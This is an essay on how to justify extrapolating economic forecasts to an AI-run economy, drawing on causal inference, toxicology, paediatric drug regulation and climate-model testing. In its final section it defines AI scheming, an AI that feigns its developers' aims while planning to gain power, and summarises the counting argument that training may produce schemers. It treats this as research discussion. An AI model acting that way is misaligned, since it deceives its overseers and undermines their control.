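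The errors can be large. One well-known study of a tax credit for investment assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that if the credit was usually absent for five years and then available for one, its effect would be about 4.5 times as large as under the study's assumption.

His remedy was to estimate how people's behavior depends on the policy itself. He thought this could work for policies that follow a settled rule people understand. For the actual 1962 tax credit, he thought it would be difficult or perhaps impossible, because the policy was new and nobody could say what firms had expected. So his remedy also needs some history of similar changes.

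Later economists tried to escape the Lucas critique by building models on "deep" parameters, which describe only tastes, technology and resources. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that this does not make a model immune. One reason to agree in the case of AI is that it would change technology, which these models treat as given.

### Comparative process tracing

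In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed comparative process tracing, a way to extrapolate between systems known to differ. Researchers first learn how a cause produces its effect in the system they can study. They then check the target system only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* retells Steel's main example, which concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould on food. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but experiments on mice found no such effect. People who had eaten more of them had more liver cancer, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Feeding people aflatoxins to find out would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

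Mice, rats and humans all broke down the poison similarly in the first stage, but only mice were very efficient at making it harmless in the second. In rats, a product of the poison then attached to DNA in liver cells and caused an unusual number of mutations of one kind. Human cells in the laboratory developed the same kind of mutation. The researchers concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

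Steel's method saves the most work when every effect of the cause must pass through one late stage. Any earlier difference that matters will show up there, so researchers can check that stage and skip the others.

Knowing the mechanism usually justifies only a modest conclusion. Steel's argument supports the claim that aflatoxins cause some cancer in humans, provided they don't also prevent cancer by another route, but it does not give a rate. Humans had more of the DNA damage than rats did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit for the effect in humans. But Trott points out that a sceptic could ask whether the difference comes from comparing human cells in a dish with cells in living rats. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, adds that several mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so matching statistics do not prove that the mechanism is the same.

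Even a correct account of a mechanism can fail to predict the effects of a change that alters the mechanism. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But farmers now had to harvest quickly to plant again, so landowners rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Poorer villagers lost wages, along with the feasts, bonuses and lenient rents that landowners had offered to secure workers at harvest time. Someone who understood the village perfectly before the project could have predicted the larger harvest but missed these losses.

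Steel calls such changes structure-altering, and Russo connects them with Lucas's critique. Machines that could do most work would be a far larger change of the same kind, because they too would remove employers' reason to keep workers loyal.

### The extrapolator's circle

Steel's method is meant to solve a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they can't study the target directly. To justify it, they have to show that the target resembles the system they studied in the ways that matter. But if they knew that much about the target, they might already know the answer and have no need to extrapolate.

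Marcellesi (2015) replies in *External Validity* that philosophers already know when a prediction about a new population is justified. Given the right premises about how the two populations are related, the prediction follows by deduction. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to require a theory of extrapolation to break the circle.

He is right about the logic, but the circle concerns how anyone could know the premises. The argument "this economy works like that one, so the policy will have the same effect" is valid but useless to someone who doubts that the economies are alike. Khosrowi (2021) makes this objection in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* and adds that even if researchers could reliably check the premises, the evidence they gathered might be enough to predict the effect without the original study.

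Khosrowi calls this the extrapolator's bind rather than a circle, because it is often a matter of degree and a circle is either complete or absent. He suggests asking whether the prediction would change if the original study had found something different, and how much confidence would be lost without the study. If the answers are "no" and "very little", the prediction rests almost entirely on evidence about the target. For Khosrowi, a successful extrapolation answers the question people wanted answered, is sufficiently justified and accurate, and still depends on the original study.

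The last condition matters to someone deciding whether to pay for a study, but a forecaster can ignore it because a prediction based entirely on good evidence about the target is as useful as any other. More importantly for forecasters, Khosrowi points out that precise predictions need much more support than vague ones. Predicting that AI will raise growth requires some similarity between the past and future economies, while predicting that growth will reach 19 percent requires the same equations and nearly the same parameters.

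#### Why process tracing stalls on new interventions

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) argues that Steel's method works best for explaining something that has already happened. In Steel's aflatoxin example, both aflatoxin exposure and liver cancer already existed in humans, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancer. Policy makers, however, usually want to predict the effects of something the target population has never experienced.

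His example is free insecticide-treated bed nets. They reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people use them as fishing nets. Where nobody has ever received a net, there are no statistics on what people do with them. Handing out nets would provide those statistics, but it would also answer the original question of whether nets reduce malaria there.

Khosrowi sees a partial solution. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. People may be overconfident or say whatever will get them free nets, so researchers should compare several sources. This evidence can't show how many infections the nets would prevent, but it can reveal a difference that would make the prediction wrong. Similarly, forecasters can't observe a whole AI economy in advance, but they can test parts of the process.

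#### Starting from the target

In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) thinks researchers create much of the problem of extrapolation by establishing a result in an experiment and then asking where else it holds. He would instead start with a claim about the target and ask what evidence would support it and what other explanations that evidence could rule out.

He uses a simple calculation to show when studying another system is better than studying the target directly. Let p be the chance that the best direct study of the target gets the right answer, q the chance that a study of the other system gets the right answer about that system, and r the chance that its result carries over to the target. By his calculation, the indirect study is worthwhile only if r × q is greater than p. If p is 0.7 and r is 0.85, q must be above about 0.82.

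The calculation is a useful warning that errors compound, but it assumes researchers must choose between the two routes, when they can combine them. It also doesn't help when a direct study is impossible, as it is for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

Reiss gives a more useful account of how indirect evidence can help. Every known human carcinogen that scientists have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. Reiss calls this a bridge principle, and it makes a positive animal test some evidence that a substance causes cancer in humans, even if nobody knows whether the mechanisms match. The strength of that evidence depends on how often substances harmless to humans also test positive. If half of them did, a positive result would raise the probability that a substance is a human carcinogen from 10 percent to only 18 percent.

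A bridge principle needs a record of many past cases, which toxicologists have for carcinogens. Economists have no comparable record of economies before and after machines took over most work, so Reiss's approach gives them a good starting question but little evidence for answering it. Reiss also doubts that process tracing can supply the missing evidence, because social mechanisms are hard to learn about even in the system researchers study directly.

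### The transport formula

Computer scientists have worked out exactly which similarities a prediction needs. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine an experiment in Los Angeles that measured the effect of a treatment on people of each age. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the result for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

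where the sum is over all values of z. The term P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y in the experiment when researchers give treatment x to people of kind z, such as those aged 40. P\*(z) is the share of people of that kind in the target population. In words, take the effect on each kind of person from the study, weight it by how common that kind is in the target, and add up the results.

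Suppose a training course adds 10 points to the test scores of novices and 2 points to those of experts. A study in which half the workers are novices finds an average gain of 6 points. In a company where only 10 percent are novices, the average gain would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points. Applying the study's average to that company would predict more than twice the real gain.

The formula is reliable only if each kind of worker responds the same way in both places. Suppose the study counted everyone in their first year at the company as a novice, and the target company hires most of its new staff from competitors. Its "novices" are then mostly experts, and the formula will predict too large a gain. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a modeller can't detect this from data on the label alone. Different causal explanations can fit the same data but require different formulas, so the modeller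 needs to know why the populations differ.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. They assume that any unmarked mechanism is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. Their diagrams make the assumptions public, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked of Hanson in 2008.

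Khosrowi objects that people rarely know enough about a real target to draw such a diagram, and that someone who did might be able to work out the effect without the study. This limits how often the method can produce a number, but even when it can't, the diagram is useful because it shows which fact is missing.

#### Workers who were not in the study

Now suppose the target company's workforce is 10 percent novices, 60 percent experts and 30 percent AI agents. The formula gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × e = 2.2 + 0.3e, where e is the effect of the course on AI agents. The study doesn't constrain e, because no AI agent took part in it. If e could be anything from −10 to 10, the average effect could be anything from −0.8 to 5.2 points.

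*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) examines whether the results of an experiment in northern Uganda apply to the rest of the region. In the experiment, groups of young adults received grants averaging about $7,500 to learn a trade or start a business. Those who received money did 337 more hours of vocational training than those who didn't. Weighting the results to match the rest of northern Uganda reduced the estimate to 207 hours. It also halved the estimated gain in earnings, and the smaller estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

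Even the lower estimates come only from people in the experiment who had completed an application and passed a screening, so they exclude anyone who lacked the motivation to apply. A perfect measure of motivation would not fix this, because the researchers never saw how an unmotivated person used the money. Huang shows that the resulting error depends on the share of people missing and on how differently they would respond, and suggests calculating how large that difference would have to be to overturn the result.

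Having few people of some kind in a study is a milder problem than having none. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) divides a target population into well-represented, underrepresented and unrepresented groups, and applies ordinary weighting only to the well-represented group. According to *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026), if a group could never have been in the study, researchers need to either make additional assumptions or narrow the target population. In the training example, the narrower target would be the company's human workers, whose expected gain is 3.1 points.

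### Which parts of a growth model would stay the same?

Dominic Coey applied the same concern to Jones and Tonetti's growth model in March 2026. He thinks their model is a reasonable way to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. But he doubts that parameters fitted to the past forty years or more are structural, in the sense of staying the same when AI does research. The central equation, in Coey's summary, is

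dQ/dt = q × R^λ × Q^φ.

Q is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of research, and q sets the overall pace. λ measures how much discovery increases when more researchers work at the same time. It is below one if they duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. A higher φ means that past ideas help more or hinder less. The φ in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth corresponds to 1 − φ here.

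When research grows at a steady rate, ideas grow at λ/(1 − φ) times that rate, so data from steady growth reveal only this ratio, not λ and φ separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty for the economy as a whole. It also considers a different equation, in which the growth of ideas depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers.

The table compares three versions that could all describe a few decades of roughly steady growth. In each, ideas grow by 2 percent a year until AI suddenly multiplies the number of researchers by 100.

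| Version | Growth rate of ideas just after the change |
|---|---|
| λ = 1, φ = 0 | 200% a year |
| λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 | 20% a year |
| Logarithm of researchers, starting from one million | 2.7% a year |

The gap arises because research has never suddenly increased a hundredfold. An economist could know the basic mechanism, that researchers build on earlier ideas and sometimes duplicate each other's work, and still be unable to choose between the rows.

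#### More researchers at once

Coey suggests that AI may raise λ by helping scientists direct their efforts and explore possible explanations more efficiently. AI could also lower λ, because a thousand copies of one system may all try the same thing.

The parameter λ is unusually easy to test with AI. Experimenters can give the same problem to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI agents that start with the same knowledge, and compare how much each team discovers. Since Q is the same for every team, any difference reflects λ. Nobody could run this experiment properly with human scientists, because they can't be copied. If the gain from each tenfold increase matched the gain in human research, that would be evidence that λ was stable for problems of that kind, at least up to the largest team tested.

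Current estimates differ even on the range λ can take. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) averages estimates from three areas of AI software research and gets 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for 1 − φ. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before, if AI does all the research. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that λ can't be above one, because working in parallel makes research less efficient. If λ were one and the other estimate stayed the same, progress would slow very slightly with each doubling, so the first paper's prediction of an explosion depends on a value of λ that the second assumes is impossible.

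Research effort may have grown faster than the data show, which could explain the high value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates effort from the growth of staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power used by AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. The data on these inputs are rough. By one estimate, the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose staff were the only input and software efficiency tripled every year. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) would then be 1.6 if staff had doubled each year, which implies acceleration, but exactly one if staff had tripled.

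#### Building on past ideas

Coey expects AI to raise φ as well, by making it easier to find earlier work and combine it in new ways. *Bridging Distant Ideas* gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, AI makes ideas easier to combine, but research firms start to combine ideas that are closer together. Beyond a certain level of automation, the second effect outweighs the first, and further use of AI slows the growth of knowledge.

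To test whether φ is stable, researchers would have to record how much effort each successive improvement of the same size takes in one field, using the same AI system throughout, and compare the increase in effort with the increase before AI. This takes longer than testing λ, and early results could be misleading. An AI system that reads the whole literature may quickly make all the discoveries people had overlooked, so past ideas would seem to have become much more useful. Once that backlog was gone, effort might rise as fast as it used to. Researchers would need to follow a field through several doublings to distinguish this temporary gain from a lasting change.

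#### How much research each unit of spending buys

The pace parameter, q, depends on what counts as a researcher. If economists count only humans, AI's contribution will look like a sudden rise in q. If they count AI systems too, q may barely change, but they then have to decide how many human researchers each system equals.

Jones and Tonetti treat research as a single quantity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* separates it into researchers and the computing power they use for experiments, which introduces another elasticity of substitution. If that elasticity is low, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists can estimate the elasticity from how companies adjust when chips become more expensive relative to staff. But in those data each researcher has a great deal of computing power, and no laboratory has a million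 researchers sharing the chips that a thousand use now. A company could test such conditions on a small scale by giving many agents very little computing power for experiments and measuring how much their progress slows.

#### From ideas to production

Two more parameters, θₖ and θₗ, determine how much a larger stock of ideas improves machines and people at their tasks. Nobody has shown that the rate Jones and Tonetti chose for people was stable in the past, so there is little basis for assuming it will be stable in future. Researchers could begin to test its stability by measuring how quickly people improve at particular hard-to-automate tasks, with and without AI assistance.

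Coey's main objection to this part of the model is that it assumes a single stock of ideas improves every task. If a few tasks held back the whole economy, anyone who improved them could make a fortune, so he expects research to move towards them. This point is his closest to Lucas's, because it concerns how people would respond to the new conditions. Economists can check whether research already moves this way by measuring whether research spending on a task rises with that task's share of total costs. If it doesn't, the single stock may be a reasonable simplification. Coey also notes that a single stock can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI.

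The model also assumes that, on average, machines next take over the tasks with the highest labour costs, which are also those at which people are least productive. In January Jones and Tonetti described this as their one key assumption. Economists can test it each year by comparing the tasks that firms have just automated with those that they haven't. AI's early success at programming, which is slow and expensive for people, seems to fit the assumption.

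The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is harder to check. Economists could compare industries that have automated most of their work with industries that have automated little. If σ is about the same in both, it has at least stayed stable through a good deal of automation. But the long-run forecast depends on how easily an economy can substitute other tasks for the last few that remain unautomated, and no industry has automated all but a few of its tasks.

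#### What the tests would cover

Coey offers little evidence that any of these parameters has changed. He says anecdotes are accumulating and concedes that suggesting improvements to a model is much easier than building a better one. His essay is a good reason to test the parameters, but not to replace them with more favourable ones. Raising λ and φ because AI might help research, while ignoring the reasons it might not, would mean choosing a model because of the conclusion it gives.

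In the terms used for medical trials, AI systems that do research are now underrepresented in the data rather than unrepresented. Companies have records of what these systems can do on many research tasks, so economists no longer have to assume that they behave like extra people. But economists still have no data to put in the formula for tasks that AI can't do yet.

The tests would also take place while people still do most of the work. Even if λ and φ stayed the same while AI did a tenth of research, they might change when it did nearly all of it, as the Malaysian village changed when a second harvest made machines worth renting. Repeating the tests as AI's share grows would at least show whether the values had begun to change.

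## What do climate science, toxicology and medicine require before extrapolating?

Toxicologists, drug regulators and climate scientists have published standards for accepting predictions about cases they can't fully test. Toxicologists check whether a new chemical resembles the ones a model was built on. Before applying adult trial results to children, drug regulators assess how similar the two groups are, and they ask for new trials where the similarity is doubtful. Climate scientists test their models on ancient climates. Forecasters of an AI economy could use part of each standard, but they have few comparable cases and can test only parts of the economy they want to predict.

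### Chemicals that nobody has tested

Toxicologists can't test every industrial chemical on animals, so they also use models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. These models are called quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSARs. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what regulators should know about such a model. OECD (2004) lists five items:

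- "a defined endpoint", meaning the exact effect the model predicts, such as the concentration that kills half the fish in 96 hours;
- "an unambiguous algorithm", so that other people can reproduce the predictions;
- "a defined domain of applicability";
- "appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity", which separate a model's fit to its own data from its success on new chemicals;
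- "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

Because of the words "if possible", regulators can accept a model that nobody can explain, as long as its developer has looked for a mechanism and recorded the result. This is a much weaker demand than Lucas's or Steel's. Toxicologists can accept this weaker demand because they have tested many chemicals and can count how often a model is right about similar ones. Growth forecasters have no such count for economies run by machines, so they need the mechanism more.

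OECD (2007) defines a model's applicability domain as the range of chemicals and effects for which it makes predictions "with a given reliability". Its example is a series of alcohols, each with one more carbon atom than the last. Suppose toxicologists have measured the narcotic effect of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, which have 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 carbon atoms, and the effect rises in a straight line with molecular weight. They can use the line to predict the effect of pentanol, which has 5. Methanol (1) is outside the domain because it is lighter than every alcohol they measured, and octanol (8) is outside because it is heavier.

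Other series show why this caution is sensible. The toxicity of aldehydes follows a regular pattern up to about ten carbon atoms, but longer aldehydes act by a different mechanism and don't fit the pattern. In a related series, the smallest member, acrolein, is considerably more toxic than one would predict from the others.

#### Leverage

When a model uses several properties, a chemical can be inside the range of each one and still be an unusual combination. Toxicologists therefore often calculate leverage, which measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training set, the chemicals used to build the model. For a model with one property, the standard formula is

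h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Here n is the number of training chemicals, x is the new chemical's value, and x̄ is the average value in the training set. The sum is of the training chemicals' squared distances from that average. The usual cut-off is three times the average leverage of the training chemicals, or 3p/n, where p is the number of properties plus one.

The five alcohols have an average of 4.4 carbon atoms, and their squared distances from that average add up to 17.2. The cut-off is 3 × 2/5, or 1.2.

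| New alcohol | Carbon atoms | Leverage | Inside the range of the data? | Below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 1 | 0.87 | No | Yes |
| Pentanol | 5 | 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| Octanol | 8 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| Nonanol | 9 | 1.43 | No | No |

The two tests give different results for methanol and octanol because the leverage cut-off is lenient when the training set is small. A modeller who wanted to use the model for octanol could choose the leverage test and truthfully report that octanol had passed. The test therefore constrains modellers only if they choose it before they know which cases will pass.

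Larger training sets make the cut-off stricter. In a model of how 86 chemicals poison the fathead minnow, a small fish, the cut-off was 0.07. Two of the eight new chemicals exceeded it, as did six in the training set.

Leverage misses any difference that the chosen properties don't measure. Simple esters and simple hydrocarbon chains, with or without an added halogen atom such as chlorine, all affect fish in the same mild way. But an ester with a halogen atom in one particular position reacts with large molecules in the body and is far more toxic. Such a chemical could have low leverage because its weight and solubility are ordinary, even though the model's prediction for it is badly wrong. An animal's body can also turn a fairly harmless chemical into a dangerous one.

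The OECD describes a stricter procedure with four checks. Toxicologists first check whether the chemical's properties fall within the range the model covers, and then whether the chemical is similar to those the model predicted correctly. Next, they look for the reactive groups thought to cause the effect, and estimate whether the body would convert the chemical into something more active. Predictions are more reliable for chemicals that pass all four checks, but fewer chemicals pass.

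#### Predictions outside the domain

Regulators learned from experience with QSARs that even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds checks on each prediction: whether the input is correct, whether the chemical is within the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether it suits the decision. Regulators also expect developers to say whether they chose a mechanism before building the model or found one afterwards. This is useful because people can usually think of an explanation for a pattern they have already seen.

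If a chemical is clearly outside the domain, the prediction "should not be considered further" without a valid justification, such as that nobody can carry out the experiment but someone still needs a number. Every forecaster of an AGI economy could claim this exception. It explains why people would use such a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more reliable.

Economists could calculate leverage for their own models. Suppose the automated share of tasks rose steadily from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, in line with Jones and Tonetti's estimates, and an economist fitted a straight line relating productivity growth to that share, using 74 annual observations. The cut-off would be 0.08, which would allow forecasts up to an automated share of about 88 percent. A fully automated economy would have a leverage of 0.14 and fall outside the domain.

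Even 88 percent is probably too generous. The observations all come from one country, and each year is much like the one before, so they contain far less information than tests of 74 different chemicals. Using leverage also assumes that the next tasks to be automated will resemble the earlier ones. If some of them are weak links, an economist who relies on it makes the same mistake as a toxicologist who overlooks the halogen atom.

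### Using adult trials for children

Drug regulators want to avoid unnecessary trials in children, but children's bodies can respond differently from adults'. Yao, in *ICH E11A*, quotes a 1994 US rule that let companies rely on adult studies if regulators concluded that the course of the disease and the drug's effects were similar enough in adults and children. The current standard, E11A, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators agree on common technical guidelines. The European Medicines Agency published the final text as *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), and it took effect in the European Union in January 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration announced its own version in *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024).

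Under E11A, a company compares children with adults in three respects:

- The disease: its causes, symptoms and course. Heart failure often has different causes in adults and children, but heart failure due to dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart is enlarged and weak, is similar in both. A company can extrapolate for those patients alone.
- The drug's pharmacology: how the body absorbs, distributes and removes the drug, and how the drug acts. Immature organs can change both.
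- The response to treatment: if a drug works only through a receptor that babies lack for their first six months, it can't help younger babies.

Regulators used to treat similarity of disease as a matter of yes or no. E11A treats all three similarities as matters of degree, and the new evidence that companies need depends on what remains uncertain. Roughly, the options are:

| What is already known | New evidence from children |
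|---|---|
| The disease is similar, and the same exposure to the drug should have a similar effect | Drug levels in the blood, to find the dose that gives children the same exposure |
| Matching exposure is not enough, but a biological marker tracks the benefit | Drug levels and the marker |
| It is still unclear how well the drug works in children | A trial in which every child gets the drug, or one that compares them with patients from other studies |
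| Only a direct comparison can settle the remaining doubts | A randomized controlled trial |

In a few cases, companies need no new data. At the other extreme, the adult results may do little more than allow a smaller randomized trial.

Exposure depends on how much of a drug is in the body and for how long. Suppose the right dose for a 70-kilogram adult is 100 milligrams. Scaling by weight alone would give a 20-kilogram child 29 milligrams, but small bodies usually remove drugs faster for their size. A common rule, which assumes that the rate of removal rises with weight to the power 0.75, gives 39 milligrams. Doctors can then take blood samples from a few children to check whether this dose produces the intended exposure. E11A tells companies to set the acceptable range beforehand so that they can't choose one to fit the results.

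The blood samples help avoid the extrapolator's circle in practice, because they test one uncertain step in children without repeating the whole adult trial. Economists can likewise test AI agents on particular tasks, but nobody can collect even a small sample of data from an economy in which machines do most work.

#### How much of the answer comes from adults?

When children do need their own trial, researchers can combine its results with adult data. Suppose adult trials found an improvement of 10 points, and researchers weight that finding as if it came from 60 children. A trial of 40 children then finds an improvement of 4 points. The combined estimate is (60 × 10 + 40 × 4)/100, or 7.6 points, and most of it comes from the adult data.

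E11A asks companies to state how much weight they give the adult data and to show how the result changes with other weights. They can also use methods that automatically reduce the weight when adults and children respond differently. Either way, an analysis of the children's data alone "should always be provided", so a company that wants approval can't report the 7.6 without also reporting the 4.

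Growth forecasters could easily adopt this rule. For example, a forecast might combine the computer industry's past rate of automation with the faster rate that OpenAI's data suggest for research tasks. It should report the result from each source separately and the weight each received. Readers could then see whether the forecast relied mostly on past automation or on the limited evidence about current AI.

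Adult data can't reveal harms that only children can suffer. Steroids, for example, can slow children's growth, so regulators may want companies to follow young patients for years after a drug is approved. Past economic data have a similar gap because they come from economies of people, so they can't show what happens when employers can copy their workers.

E11A also encourages companies to include adolescents in adult trials when the three similarities are strong enough. The adolescents' results can then help researchers extrapolate to younger children, although extrapolating to newborns remains difficult because their organs change so quickly. Forecasters could similarly study the most automated firms first and check their predictions as other firms catch up. But even the most automated firms still hire and sell in an economy of human workers, so studying them can't show what happens to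 wages and prices once every firm is equally automated.

### Testing climate models on the ice age

Climate scientists can test a model on past climates far colder or warmer than today's, since they can't experiment on the next century's atmosphere. One of a model's most important results is its sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, judged that the true figure is very likely between 2 and 5°C. A prominent American model, CESM2, has a sensitivity above 5°C.

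The climate model CESM2 reproduces 20th-century warming well, but this is weak evidence for the model because its developers adjusted it to match historical temperature trends, as RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists, notes. A good match can also come from two errors that cancel out. Industry emits greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and aerosols, tiny particles that mostly cool it. A model that exaggerates both effects can still reproduce past warming, as these invented numbers show (heating in watts per square metre).

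| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per unit of heating | 0.5°C | 0.8°C |
| Heating so far (greenhouse gases minus aerosols) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 |
| Warming so far | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Warming if greenhouse heating doubles and aerosols stay the same | 2.5°C | 3.4°C |
| Cooling in an ice age with heating of −8 and no industrial aerosols | 4.0°C | 6.4°C |

The historical record can't separate the two models, but the ice age can, because there was no industrial pollution to hide the difference.

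The last ice age was at its coldest about 21,000 years ago. Evidence suggests that the planet was then 5.6°C colder than before industrialization (range 4.4 to 6.8°C). In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model Version 2*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran the climate model CESM2 under ice-age conditions and got a cooling of more than 11°C. They concluded that the model's high climate sensitivity was incompatible with the evidence and that its forecasts of future warming were probably too high.

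Scientists later traced much of the problem to how CESM2 calculated clouds. It set an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud and updated some cloud processes too rarely. Changing both lowered the sensitivity to about 4°C, and the model still matched the 20th century. Finding these errors gives a better reason to distrust the original forecast than the failed test alone, because it shows what went wrong. But the scientists used the ice age to choose the corrections, so an independent test of the corrected version would need another period, such as one of the warm periods millions of years ago.

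#### What the IPCC did with "hot" models

Of 50 models of CESM2's generation, 8 had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. RealClimate reports that most of these came from respected groups whose models match the present climate very well. As in the tests of economic models, a close fit to familiar conditions was a poor predictor of performance in unfamiliar ones.

The IPCC estimated climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence: physical processes, measured temperatures, ancient climates, and relationships across models between sensitivity and things scientists can observe. In its temperature projections, it then gave less weight to models outside the resulting range instead of simply averaging all the models. When it compared models with the ice age and two ancient warm periods, it marked those with a sensitivity below 2°C as well as those above 5°C. Applying the same standard to low and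 high models makes it harder to dismiss the high ones merely because their forecasts are unwelcome.

The IPCC still used the hot models to map what the world would look like at 1.5, 2 or 4°C of warming. A model that warms too quickly may still describe the world well at a given level of warming, even though it reaches that level too early. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that researchers who study local effects, such as changes in rainfall, had no equally simple way to avoid giving these models too much weight. In *Climate simulations*, Hausfather and colleagues (2022) urged these researchers to follow the IPCC in weighting models by how well they reproduce other evidence.

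Economists can separate timing from effects in the same way, as Karger and colleagues did in their survey. A growth model might usefully describe an economy in which machines do 90 percent of tasks even if it predicts the wrong year for reaching that level.

Tests on past climates work because air, water and ice obeyed the same physics in the ice age as they do now. The evidence is also precise enough to rule out a cooling of 11°C. Economists can also test their models on earlier periods, such as the rise of farming or the start of industry, if they don't use those periods to fit the models. Von Foerster's population formula would have failed this kind of test in 1960, because it gave an impossible date for the first human. But estimates of ancient output are rough, and people did most of the work in every past economy. Failing such a test would therefore reveal a serious problem with a growth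 model, but passing would show only that the model works when people are still essential.

### Agreement inside "model-land"

Models can agree with each other without matching the real world, especially when they all leave out the same thing. In *Escape from model-land*, the physicists Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean a hypothetical world in which "mathematical simulations are evaluated against other mathematical simulations" and everyone knows exactly how each model is wrong. In the real world, they argue, it is unclear why the spread of results from several imperfect models should represent the probabilities of what will happen.

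Their economic example is a type of model that many central banks used before the financial crisis of 2007–08. These models had no financial sector, so a banking collapse may well have been impossible in them. A hundred such models could all have predicted no collapse because they shared this omission. Growth models of AI also share assumptions, including the secure property rights that Kulveit worries about, so their agreement is not evidence that those assumptions will hold.

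Thompson and Smith also doubt that adding detail reliably improves a model. It can make the model less accurate, because each added process interacts with all the others. In many complex systems, a small error in the equations can eventually produce a very large error in the forecast, even if the starting data are perfect.

"Escape from Model-Land" describes two ways to relate a model's results to the real world, and the task determines which is available. In a "weather-like" task, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the closing price of oil, forecasters use the same model repeatedly and soon learn how often it is right. In a "climate-like" task, the outcome arrives too late or only once, as when physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Forecasters then have to rely on expert judgement about how far the model can be trusted, and state its known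 limits.

The IPCC's 2013 report shows how experts can turn this judgement into a number. Ninety percent of the climate models' results for the global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range. The IPCC's experts gave the real temperature only about a two in three chance of falling within that range, which raised the chance of an outcome outside it from 10 percent to about 33 percent. Thompson and Smith point out that these experts had worked on the models themselves, so they were admitting limits in their own work. Thompson and Smith contrast this with the Bank of England, which presents the ranges in its economic forecasts directly as probabilities.

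Expert judgement is also the step most easily biased toward a preferred conclusion, because experts can widen or shift a range without having to justify the change with a calculation. If the adjustment is published, readers can at least see how much of the forecast comes from the models and how much from expert judgement.

Some AI forecasts, such as those of METR's time horizons, are weather-like. Companies release new systems every few months, so forecasters soon learn how well their methods work, at least while METR can still measure the horizons. Forecasts of growth in an AGI economy are climate-like. Thompson and Smith put even forecasts of next year's GDP in this group, because the economy and the models may change a lot before anyone asks the same question again.

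For long-run projections, economists would have to follow the IPCC's example and estimate how likely their models are to be wrong altogether. Jones and Tonetti, for instance, give three long-run outcomes that fit their data equally well. They could add a probability that the actual outcome will be none of the three.

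## Which procedures limit choosing a model for its conclusion?

An economist who publishes the chance that all the models are wrong can still choose that figure to suit a preferred conclusion. Researchers have devised procedures that leave less room for such choices and make them harder to hide, though all have loopholes. Researchers can test an argument on a case whose answer they already know, name in advance the observations that would count against a model, report the results of every defensible model, or design a test together with their opponents.

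### Try the argument on a known case

An AI is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for aims of its own. One argument that training would probably produce such an AI is based on counting possible goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well during training, so that it could pursue the goal later. An AI that isn't scheming gets high scores only if it has one of a few specific goals. On this argument, a trained AI will probably be a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith described the argument in a report on scheming, but he prefers a looser version, in which the possibility of scheming only deserves substantial weight.

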